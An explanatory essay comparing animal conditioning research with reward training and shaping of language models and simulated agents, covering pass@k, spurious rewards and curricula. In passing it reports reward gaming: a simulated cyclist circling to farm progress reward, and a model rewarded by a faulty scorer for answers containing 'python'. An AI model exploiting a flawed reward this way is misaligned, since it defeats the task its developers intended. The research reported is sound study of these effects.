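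The animals also behaved unexpectedly when food followed every ball. This pairing had increased rats' contact with the ball, but it did not do so consistently in these species. Instead, all except the cotton rats learned to go to the food tray while the ball was still rolling. Deer mice, for example, had their heads in the tray on about 73% of these trials, compared with 10% before the ball signaled food. They had learned to use the ball as a cue to go and wait for the pellet.

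Timberlake and Washburne thought the balls might have been too heavy, or come too close together, to prompt hunting unless the animals had to touch them. Once the animals started touching the ball, they were slow to stop. After 14 days of trials without food, the four more predatory species still touched it on 35% to 52.5% of trials.

### Rats that go to the signal and rats that go to the food

If a lever appears a few seconds before food arrives somewhere else, some rats approach and handle the lever, while others go to the food tray and wait. Researchers call the first response sign-tracking and the second goal-tracking. Some animals switch between the two, according to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating.

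Flagel, Clark and colleagues, in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), studied two lines of rats bred for high or low activity in an unfamiliar place. A lever appeared for eight seconds before each feeding. Over time, rats from the active line approached the lever, and rats from the inactive line approached the food tray. Both groups learned their response at about the same rate, so the rats that approached the tray had also learned that the lever predicted food.

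The lever did have a different value for the two groups. Flagel and colleagues later let the rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without any food. Rats in both lines did this more than control rats that had received the lever and food at unrelated times, but the difference from controls was greater in the signal-approaching line.

This may help explain why drift affects some animals and not others. In the deposit task, the animal has to give up the object that signals food. A rat that finds such signals attractive should have more trouble letting go of a ball than one that goes straight to the food tray. The 20% of the Brelands' chickens that failed with the capsules may also have been the birds most attracted to signals for food. But the Brelands did not measure this attraction in their chickens, and Flagel's rats could approach the lever without losing or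 delaying any food. A direct test would sort rats by how they respond to a lever, then measure how long they hold on to a ball.

### Dopamine and the attraction of the signal

Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to communicate. According to a popular theory, brief bursts of dopamine represent the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which is the quantity r − v that drives learning in Dayan and colleagues' model. At first the food is a surprise and produces a burst. As the animal learns that the lever predicts food, the burst should move to the lever. According to a rival theory, dopamine makes the signal itself, here the lever, attractive, an effect called incentive salience.

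The two theories make different predictions for rats that understand the signal but are not attracted to it. If dopamine represents prediction, the dopamine response to the lever should grow in both groups, since both learned what the lever meant. If dopamine is tied to the signal's attraction, the response should grow mainly in the rats that approach the signal.

Flagel and colleagues recorded dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, in five rats from each line over six days of training. In the signal-approaching rats, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank. In the food-approaching rats, the response to the food stayed about the same and the response to the lever did not grow reliably. The results were similar in 11 rats that had not been bred for activity, six of which approached the signal and five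 the food.

They then gave rats from both lines flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, during seven training sessions. Both lines performed worse on the drug. In an eighth session without it, the signal-approaching rats still did not approach the lever, whereas the food-approaching rats went to the tray as readily as rats trained without the drug. Blocking dopamine had therefore prevented only the signal-approaching rats from learning their response.

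In Dayan and colleagues' model, the push toward the signal depends on how well the signal predicts food, v, and on a weight, ω. Two rats with the same v could behave differently because one has a larger ω. Flagel's results fit this model and suggest that the dopamine response to the lever is related to the push as a whole, not just to v. They do less to explain why the Brelands' pigs took weeks to slow down. When some of the ordinary rats had four more sessions, the difference in dopamine between the two types stayed stable, with no sign of the long, gradual change that drift seems to involve.

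The signal-approaching line also has poorer impulse control and is more sensitive to drugs that act like dopamine, so the effect of flupenthixol might partly reflect some other difference between the lines. Later experiments, described in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, used light to suppress dopamine neurons only while the signal was present. This interfered with learning to approach the signal but not with learning to approach the food. Such brief suppression is less likely than a drug to affect the animal's general activity. The review concludes that the evidence fits incentive salience better than a theory based purely on prediction error.

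The same kind of rat can learn to approach either the signal or the food, depending on what the signal is. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (Roughley and Killcross, 2019), rats approached the signal when it was a lever but approached the food when the signal was a clicking sound. Rats can seize and gnaw a lever, but not a sound. Training with a small object that an animal can pick up may therefore lead to drift that a sound would avoid.

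It is less clear whether a trainer could prevent the trouble by making the food less desirable. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that after food has lost value, rats approach the food site less but keep approaching the signal. Similarly, the poisoned rats still hunted the bearing. But *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that another group has contested the first paper's finding. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* lists the state of the reward and the animal's hunger or thirst among the things that affect approach to a signal. Boakes et al. found no effect of hunger or prefeeding on how long their rats kept the balls, so feeding an animal before a session may not make it let go sooner.

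## Language models trained by reward: what the pretrained model must already do

A language model brings what it learned from text to reward training, much as an animal brings its feeding habits to a trainer's task. Reward training works on the answers the model gives, so its starting probabilities should matter much as a rat's operant level does. Researchers can check this more directly than Skinner could, because they can train copies of the same model differently and sample hundreds of answers to one problem to see how often the model already gets it right.

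### What an update contains

Let x be a question, y an answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives that answer. The score r(y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the average score J fastest:

∇J = the average of r(y) ∇ log π(y | x), over answers y drawn from the model.

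The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more probable. No computer can average over every possible answer, so the algorithm samples a group of G answers and moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) × the sum of Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), for i = 1 to G.

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, which measures how much better or worse it scored than expected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a popular version in which the advantage is the answer's score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

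If two answers out of eight are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer. If none is right, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change.

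An answer that the model never samples has no term in the sum. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, and its trainers sample 64 answers at a time. The chance that a batch contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁶⁴, or about 0.000064. About six in 100,000 batches would contain a success.

Training can still make unsampled answers more or less likely. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so lowering some raises others. More importantly, the same weights produce every answer, so an update that favors one answer also affects similar ones. This resembles response induction in animals, in which reinforcing one response also strengthens similar ones.

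Making each step more reliable can greatly improve a model's success on long problems. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the twenty-step problem about 12% of the time, even if it never produced a right answer to that problem during training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this kind of multiplication to explain how models come to solve problems they previously couldn't.

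### Two models and a number game

In the game of Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small models with about three billion weights each, on this game. A right answer scored 1, with a bonus of 0.1 for the correct format. Training lasted 250 steps, with four sampled answers per problem.

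Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more often correct. Its accuracy finished at about 60%, while Llama's reached only 30%.

If the initial rate of right answers decided how well reward works, the two models should have improved about equally. Equal starting levels did not lead to equal gains in Shettleworth's hamsters either. Gandhi and colleagues therefore looked at how the models worked toward their answers. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four behaviors:

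- Verification is checking a result, for instance by comparing it with the target.
- Backtracking is giving up an approach that is failing and trying another.
- Subgoal setting is breaking the problem into intermediate steps.
- Backward chaining is working back from the target to the given numbers.

Before any reward, Qwen did all four substantially more often than the small Llama. A Llama with 70 billion weights generally did them more often than the small one but less often than Qwen, and it did little backtracking. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose together with its verification and backtracking. The small Llama did little verification or backtracking throughout.

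Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that the behaviors caused Qwen's greater improvement. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by changing Llama's behavior before the reward training. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model, write 1,000 worked Countdown examples that showed chosen behaviors, then trained Llama to predict this text, a step they call priming. When the examples included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under the same rewards.

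Llama reached only about 30% to 35% after priming with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler as long as the real examples. This suggests that priming did not help merely by getting Llama to write more before answering. Empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the useful behaviors.

In the most informative version, the examples displayed all four behaviors but all ended in wrong answers. Llama did as well after this priming as after priming with correct solutions, so the examples did not have to show it how to solve any particular problem. They made it check and backtrack, and the reward training could then reinforce these behaviors when they led to a right answer.

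Priming is a little like Konorski and Miller lifting the dog's leg, but they fed the dog after every lift, whereas priming changed Llama's behavior before any reward.

When the model had been primed with examples of all four behaviors, verification and backtracking increased under reward, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. Whether a behavior persists may therefore depend on what else the model can do, as well as on whether the behavior is useful.

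Gandhi and colleagues also tried preparing Llama with more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviors and others that contained few of them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets in the same format. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set, which contained 8.3 million tokens (pieces of text). The copy trained on the first set later matched Qwen at Countdown, while the other improved only a little. This makes it less likely that the earlier priming had simply taught Llama tricks for the game.

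These experiments are good evidence that the behaviors helped cause the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues also call the behaviors necessary, but that is harder to accept because Llama still reached 30% with few of them. They also studied only small models and measured the improvement on one game, in which checking and backtracking are unusually useful.

An experiment with a different family of models also supports the point that starting accuracy can mislead. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of OLMo, saved at different stages of pretraining, that each solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. After the same reward training, the best run of one copy reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. The difference must have come from something that the initial score did not measure.

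### Does reward only make known answers more likely?

A model that gives a right answer more often may be solving new problems, or just solving old ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the chance that k answers picked from these include a right one is

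1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging this over all the problems gives a steadier estimate than drawing k answers just once.

Yue and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition math problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries | Other problems, one try | Other problems, 256 tries |
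|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the problems outside the training set, the model's accuracy on one try nearly tripled, but it solved fewer of them in 256 tries than before. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and in programming and visual problems. On a contest with 30 problems, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

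The two measures can move in opposite directions because training can improve a model on some problems and worsen it on others. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 20% to 90%, but lowers its chance on another from 1% to 0.01%. Average accuracy on one try rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 tries, both models almost always solve the first problem, but the base model has a 92% chance of solving the second and the trained model has only a 2.5% chance.

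To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning.

They concluded that the abilities of reward-trained models come from the base model and do not go beyond it, but their own results contain some exceptions. One of the six training algorithms they compared, Reinforce++, left the model about half a percentage point ahead of the base model at 256 tries on all three sets of problems. Even a lead this small is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reward narrows what a model can solve.

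It is also unclear what would count as a new ability, just as it is unclear where a rat's repertoire ends. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of tries. Taken literally, this excludes almost everything, because a model gives nearly any text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. But if the chance of success rose from one in a million to one in eight, a user who asks only once would reasonably call that a new ability.

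Later work has mostly treated the losses at high k as a side effect of training rather than a fixed limit. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that they reflect how training redistributes success among problems. It also describes Zhou's explanation that the losses fall on problems the base model solves so rarely that no right answer appears in the sampled groups. Reward gives those problems no support, while updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights.

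*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 tries, but as training continued, it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Training only on problems with no right answer among eight samples raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, above the base model's level. In the group-based method, a group of eight wrong answers produces no update by itself, so the improvement presumably came from later attempts at the same problems.

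The losses do not always occur. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small OLMo model through reward training on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy on one try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta still think reward mainly makes the model use what it already knows, since the base model could solve almost all the problems. That is plausible for these problems, but the base model started so high that there was little room to discover anything else.

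Longer training may also help. ProRL, a 2025 project that extended reward training and used more varied tasks, is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such work, ProRL's model kept learning to solve new problems in some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike its training, but leveled off in others.

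### New skills made from old ones

Mathematics problems are a poor test of whether a skill is new because nobody knows exactly what a model read in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented rules for changing strings of letters so that they could control what their model knew. They first taught it to apply each rule separately, then rewarded it for right answers to problems that required applying one rule to the result of another.

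The model learned to apply pairs of rules that had not appeared together in its training. It also improved on problems with more than two rules, which had not been part of its reward training. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model could already perform that task's basic operations. When the reward training used only single rules, the model got better at applying those but did not learn to combine them.

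Yuan and colleagues think this explains some of the earlier pessimism. If a base model can already solve most of the test problems in a few hundred tries, pass@k leaves little room for a reward-trained model to do better. A fairer test would use problems that the base model rarely solves even with many tries.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes such a test. A model first learned simple substitutions in an artificial symbol system, and its trainers then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this training, it solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more tries. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 58% to 78%.

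A model must still have the component skills before reward can teach it to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models that had learned these skills with a model that had memorized how to do the combined task from examples. Reward training gave the models with the component skills an advantage that persisted up to 512 tries. The other model's advantage from reward training disappeared as the number of tries increased, so reward had only made its existing solutions more likely.

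Reward teaches a model little if it knows the parts of a task but almost never puts them together. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained only by reward on chains of four string operations got less than 3% right. Training on examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reward training after that raised it to about 50%. A model is far more likely to get a chain of two right by luck than a chain of four, which may be why reward worked without this earlier training in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

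There is less evidence that reward can produce a completely new method. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on the mathematical skills models practiced, but accuracy near zero in most tests that needed a different strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reward training, it could combine familiar kinds of motion in 60% to 70% of cases, but it almost always failed when the motion was qualitatively new. Like Page and Neuringer's pigeons, which made new sequences out of left and right pecks, these models were better at combining skills they already had than at developing new ones.

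Much of the pessimism of early 2025 came from experiments on small models with fairly short training. By late 2026 AI systems had solved many well-known open problems in mathematics, which makes it hard to believe that systems trained partly by reward cannot go beyond familiar solutions. But it is unclear how much reward contributed to these successes, because developers had also changed the pretraining text, the examples models learned from, the tools they could use and how long they could work on a problem. To measure what reward added, researchers would need to give the base model behind such a system the same tools and computing time.

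### Random rewards

If a base model already has a useful behavior, even a random reward may bring it out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding right answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

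Shao and colleagues found that Qwen often wrote code while working on mathematics problems, although it could not run the code. About 65% of its answers contained code before training, and roughly 90% or more did afterward. Qwen was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without.

If answers with and without code each stayed as accurate as before, writing code 90% of the time would raise overall accuracy by about eight points, to 57.6%. Writing code every time would add only 11.5 points in total. By this rough estimate, writing code more often accounts for perhaps half of the improvement, unless training also made the answers with code more accurate.

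It is puzzling that random rewards have any effect, because in the simple policy gradient they should cancel out. An answer is as likely to score above the group's average as below it, whatever it contains. In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a safeguard called clipping. Once the probability of a piece of text has risen by a set proportion in one round, such as a fifth, the algorithm ignores further reward for it. A piece with a probability of 1% soon reaches this limit, but one with a probability of 90% never does, because a rise of a fifth would take it past 100%. Over many random updates, this favors what the model already does most, which makes the effect more systematic than the accidental reinforcement Skinner proposed for his pigeons.

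Other researchers suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training with newly generated calculations, and Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Random rewards gave unstable results, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that meaningless rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this explanation, because correct rewards had a clear advantage on a 2025 contest whose problems were written after the models' training data ended.

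Mao and colleagues also got improvements from random rewards on artificial problems, so memorized test problems can't explain every case. They compared an OLMo model from the end of general pretraining with a slightly later copy that had begun training on more selective text. Both copies trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 and the later copy gained 13.7. The later copy's larger gains must therefore come from a difference between the models themselves.

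In one of the 16 runs with the earlier copy's answers, the later copy went from 13.5% to 80%. But picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses knowledge of the right answers, which the random rewards were supposed to exclude. The average gains are a better guide, and they are much smaller.

A faulty scorer can also strengthen bad behavior, but only if the model already produces it, because training can't reward an answer the model never gives. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the scorer accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct scorer. The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start and how much using it increased the reward.

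### How far the comparison with animals goes

In *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years suggests lessons for people who train language models. Animal trainers use a click or a beep to mark the exact moment an animal does something right, so developers might score individual parts of an answer instead of the whole. A trainer may also push a puppy into a sitting position after it makes a mistake, then reward it for sitting. Similarly, someone correcting a model could pick a better answer from its ten most likely alternatives. This advice makes use of the fact that it helps to start with something the learner almost does already.

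The table compares the two kinds of training point by point.

| Feature | Animal | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting behavior | Comes from the species and the animal's past | Comes mostly from text |
| Measure of starting behavior | Operant level | Probability of an answer |
| Ways to get a rare act | Shaping, luring, moving the animal's body | Easier problems, hints, training on examples |
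| Reward | Food that the animal eats | A number used to change the weights |
| Hunger | Affects how well food works | No counterpart |
| Signals for reward | Can attract the animal | No counterpart in simple training |
| Spread to similar behavior | Response induction | Shared weights |
| End of reward | Extinction | No change if training stops |

The similarities are strongest in the rows about starting behavior and rare acts. The rows about food differ because a model does not consume its reward and so cannot become too full to work.

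Some AI safety researchers therefore prefer to compare reward training to breeding. Someone who breeds only the dogs that sit will eventually have dogs that sit, even if none has ever been given a biscuit for sitting. This comparison leaves out the misleading food reward, but a breeder chooses among separate dogs, whereas a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a single model, using each answer to calculate the change.

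The comparison is also weak for extinction. Skinner's rats kept learning after the food stopped, but developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so the model does not unlearn an answer just because people stop scoring it. The neuroscientist first assumed that released models keep learning from their users, and corrected the essay after readers pointed out the mistake.

Even if training continues, the result depends on the algorithm. When every answer in a group scores zero, the group-based method does not change the model. The method that Gandhi and colleagues used compares each score with a predicted score. If a model that used to succeed now scores zero, its scores fall below the prediction and the algorithm makes those answers less likely, which is closer to what happened to Skinner's rats.

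The largest difference from animal training is that developers can teach a model behavior with examples. Konorski and Miller could move a dog's leg, but they could not guide the dog through a long and complicated performance. A developer can write out an entire solution and train a model to predict it word by word, so the model does not first have to produce the solution by chance. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its own base model, however many tries each got.

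When Yuan and colleagues trained their model to predict worked answers from the same data, it did not learn to combine rules the way the reward-trained model did. Examples can teach a model the skills it lacks, but it may still need practice, with rewards for right answers, to learn to combine them.

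## Shaping in machine learning: from a simulated bicycle to hard reasoning problems

Machine-learning engineers use the word "shaping" for two methods. In the first, as in animal training, they reward an easier version of a task first and raise the standard in stages. In the second, they leave the task unchanged and add reward for signs of progress. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* defines shaping in this second sense, as an artificial positive or negative increment to the task's own reward.

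Skinner also rewarded a pigeon's progress by feeding it when it turned toward the spot it was meant to peck, but he stopped rewarding turns once the pigeon made them often. Engineers may keep rewarding progress throughout training, so a learner can go on collecting the extra reward without ever finishing the task.

### A cyclist that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used rewards to train a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded the cyclist for progress toward the goal, but it learned to ride in circles. *reward shaping* (2021), a set of study notes, explains that they rewarded the cyclist for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away.

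Suppose the cyclist earns one point for every meter it gets closer and 50 points for arriving. From 100 meters away, a direct ride earns 150 points and then ends. A lap around a circle 20 meters across takes the cyclist 20 meters closer and 20 meters back, so it earns 20 points. After eight laps the cyclist has 160 points, and it can keep going.

The cyclist was doing what earned the most reward, and the fault lay in how the reward was set up. The Brelands' pigs, by contrast, delayed their own food by rooting the coins.

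Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The engineer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, a state includes its position, and the potential could be higher closer to the goal. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it gets the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. At γ = 0.99, a point on the next step counts as 0.99 points now.

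The bonuses over the first three steps, discounted in this way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign (a telescoping sum). After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task goes on forever and γ is less than 1, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the engineer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which makes the first term zero too. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus from a given start, so the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

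For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in meters, and let γ be 0.99. A cyclist that starts 100 meters away gets discounted bonuses that add up to 100 points, whether it rides straight to the goal, circles forever or stays where it is. If it stayed in place, it would get 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step, and 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The only difference is the 50 points for arriving, which the cyclist gets only if it rides to the goal.

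In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy look best, unless the engineer knows more about the task. The one exception is multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them.

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still help the learner find it sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial estimates of reward already include the potentials. The bonus therefore works like an initial guess about which states are good. A good guess speeds up learning, but a bad one slows it down because experience has to correct it. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same.

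This method is largely impractical for animal trainers. Tong, Murthy and Reddy point out in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (2025) that it is infeasible when an animal has to interrupt its behavior to collect each reward. The formula also produces negative bonuses, and a trainer cannot take back food that an animal has already eaten.

### Learning a task in stages

Krueger and Dayan (2009), in *Flexible shaping*, tested the trainer's kind of shaping on an artificial neural network. Krueger (2011), in *Sequential learning in the form of shaping*, describes the task, called 12-AX, and gives detailed results. The network receives a series of numbers and letters and must label each one "target" or "distractor". An X right after an A is a target if the last number was 1, and a Y right after a B is a target if the last number was 2. Everything else is a distractor. The network therefore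 has to remember the number for a long time and the letter for only one step.

Networks that trained on the full task from the start took an average of 186 epochs of about 150 symbols each to learn it. Krueger trained other networks in seven stages. In the first four, the correct response depended only on the last number, and the gaps between numbers grew from at most 12 symbols to at most 60. The next two stages trained the networks to remember an A and then a B for one step. They then learned the full task, the last stage, in 39 epochs. The earlier stages had taken the equivalent of 74 epochs, so the total was 113, or about 40% less than without shaping. Krueger and Dayan found that the advantage increased when the task required the network to keep track of events over longer periods.

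These gains depended on help from the experimenter. The network stored information in separate memory blocks, and Krueger gave it a fresh block for each new part of the task while switching off the blocks it had already used. When all the blocks stayed on, the final stage alone took 235 epochs, longer than learning the whole task without shaping. Later stages had overwritten what the network learned in earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic interference. Doubling the number of blocks shortened the final stage only to 210 epochs.

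Breaking a task into easy parts can slow a neural network's learning if the parts need different values for the same weights, because learning one part can then undo another. Animal trainers have less reason to worry about this, since a pigeon that learns to walk to a spot does not usually forget how to turn toward it.

### When to raise the standard

Tong and colleagues studied how quickly a trainer should move from one stage to the next. They wrote a teaching program that chooses how hard the next set of trials should be. Much like an animal trainer, it has only the student's record of successes and failures to work from.

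Their simplest student, also a program, had to perform a series of actions in the right order. It took the correct action at each step with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(q + ε)).

The number ε represents the student's innate tendency to take that action, and q represents what it has learned, starting at zero. With ε = −1.7, the untrained student gets each step right about 15% of the time. If reward raises q to 4, the student gets the step right about 91% of the time. With a 15% chance at every step, it would complete a ten-step series about once in 170 million tries, so some form of shaping is essential.

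The obvious approach is to reward the student for completing the first step, then the first two, then the first three, moving on whenever it succeeds often enough. This worked well for students with strong innate tendencies but failed abruptly when the initial chance of success at each step was below about 15%.

The cause was extinction. Suppose the student has mastered five steps and the teacher now requires six. The student performs the first five correctly, usually gets the sixth wrong, and receives no reward. Its fifth step weakens, then its fourth, and so on back toward the first. If the student happens to get the sixth step right soon enough, the reward restores the earlier steps, but otherwise the student loses them before it can learn the sixth.

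A better teacher goes back to easier trials before this happens. Tong and colleagues first used a computationally demanding planning program to find nearly ideal ways of teaching. The program kept moving back and forth between levels of difficulty. They also developed a much simpler rule that did about as well. The teacher raises the difficulty when the success rate is high, keeps it the same while the student is still improving, and lowers it when the success rate is falling.

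Platt's percentile schedule also gets easier when performance gets worse, but it ranks responses, whereas this method requires the experimenter to rank only the tasks. The method also worked for a larger network that learned to follow a simulated scent trail with gaps. Without starting on easier trails, this network never reached the end of a trail during training.

Tong and colleagues tested only simulated students. Animals may not lose earlier steps the way these students do, though researchers who train mice in virtual corridors report having to go back a stage when a mouse gets confused. *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS* describes a program that chooses trials for real mice in their home cages. The program fits a statistical model to each mouse's past choices, predicts how each type of trial would change the mouse's behavior, and picks the type that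 should bring that behavior closest to the goal.

### Partial credit, then all or nothing

The same problem arises when a language model almost never solves a task, because training on a group of answers that are all wrong leaves the model unchanged. Giving credit for partly correct answers is one way to get learning started.

*RL Grokking Recipe* tested this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept only robots whose tape contained a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen model with four billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries at each.

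Rewarding only programs that passed every test case did not improve the model, because it wrote no such programs. The researchers then made the reward equal to the share of test cases a program passed. The model improved for about 100 training steps and then leveled off, with fewer than 1% of its programs passing every case.

At that point they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. Then it rose suddenly, and by the end the model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

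The number of programs sampled helps explain the long wait. The usual setup produced 768 programs per step, or about 345,000 in 450 steps. If only one in a thousand was correct, there would still be about 345 correct programs to reinforce. The partial credit had raised the chance of success from almost zero to a level high enough for ordinary reward to work.

Unlike the reward for the bicycle, partial credit still gave the highest possible score to a program that solved the puzzle by passing every test. But a learner can get stuck on a program that passes only some of them. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which the robot should be rejected, and small changes to it may lower its score. Without partial credit, such a program gets no reward.

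The skill did not depend on partial credit, since neither the last stage of training nor the final test used it. However, the method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit slightly raised the share of test cases passed but the model still never produced a complete solution.

### Easier problems first

Engineers can also start with easier problems, as Krueger did with the 12-AX task. *RL Grokking Recipe* tried this with the same puzzles about tape sequences, which the model could not learn from all-or-nothing reward alone. The model trained on basic puzzles first, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the target puzzles.

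The two intermediate families were about equally difficult. In one, the program had to recognize repeating patterns of color. After practicing these puzzles, the model went on to solve nearly all the target puzzles in a final stage that included no easier ones. In the other, the program had to treat the colors as digits and compare the resulting number with a threshold, but the model made little progress on the target puzzles after this practice.

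The researchers explain the difference by arguing that recognizing patterns and finding sequences are similar tasks. This is plausible, but they compared only two families and proposed the explanation after seeing the results. Animal trainers have the same trouble predicting response induction.

Simply mixing easy problems with hard ones can hinder learning on the hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 tries each. Training on these problems alone raised the model's single-try accuracy on them to 13.6%. With about a thousand easier problems added to the training set, its accuracy on the hard ones reached only 2.2%.

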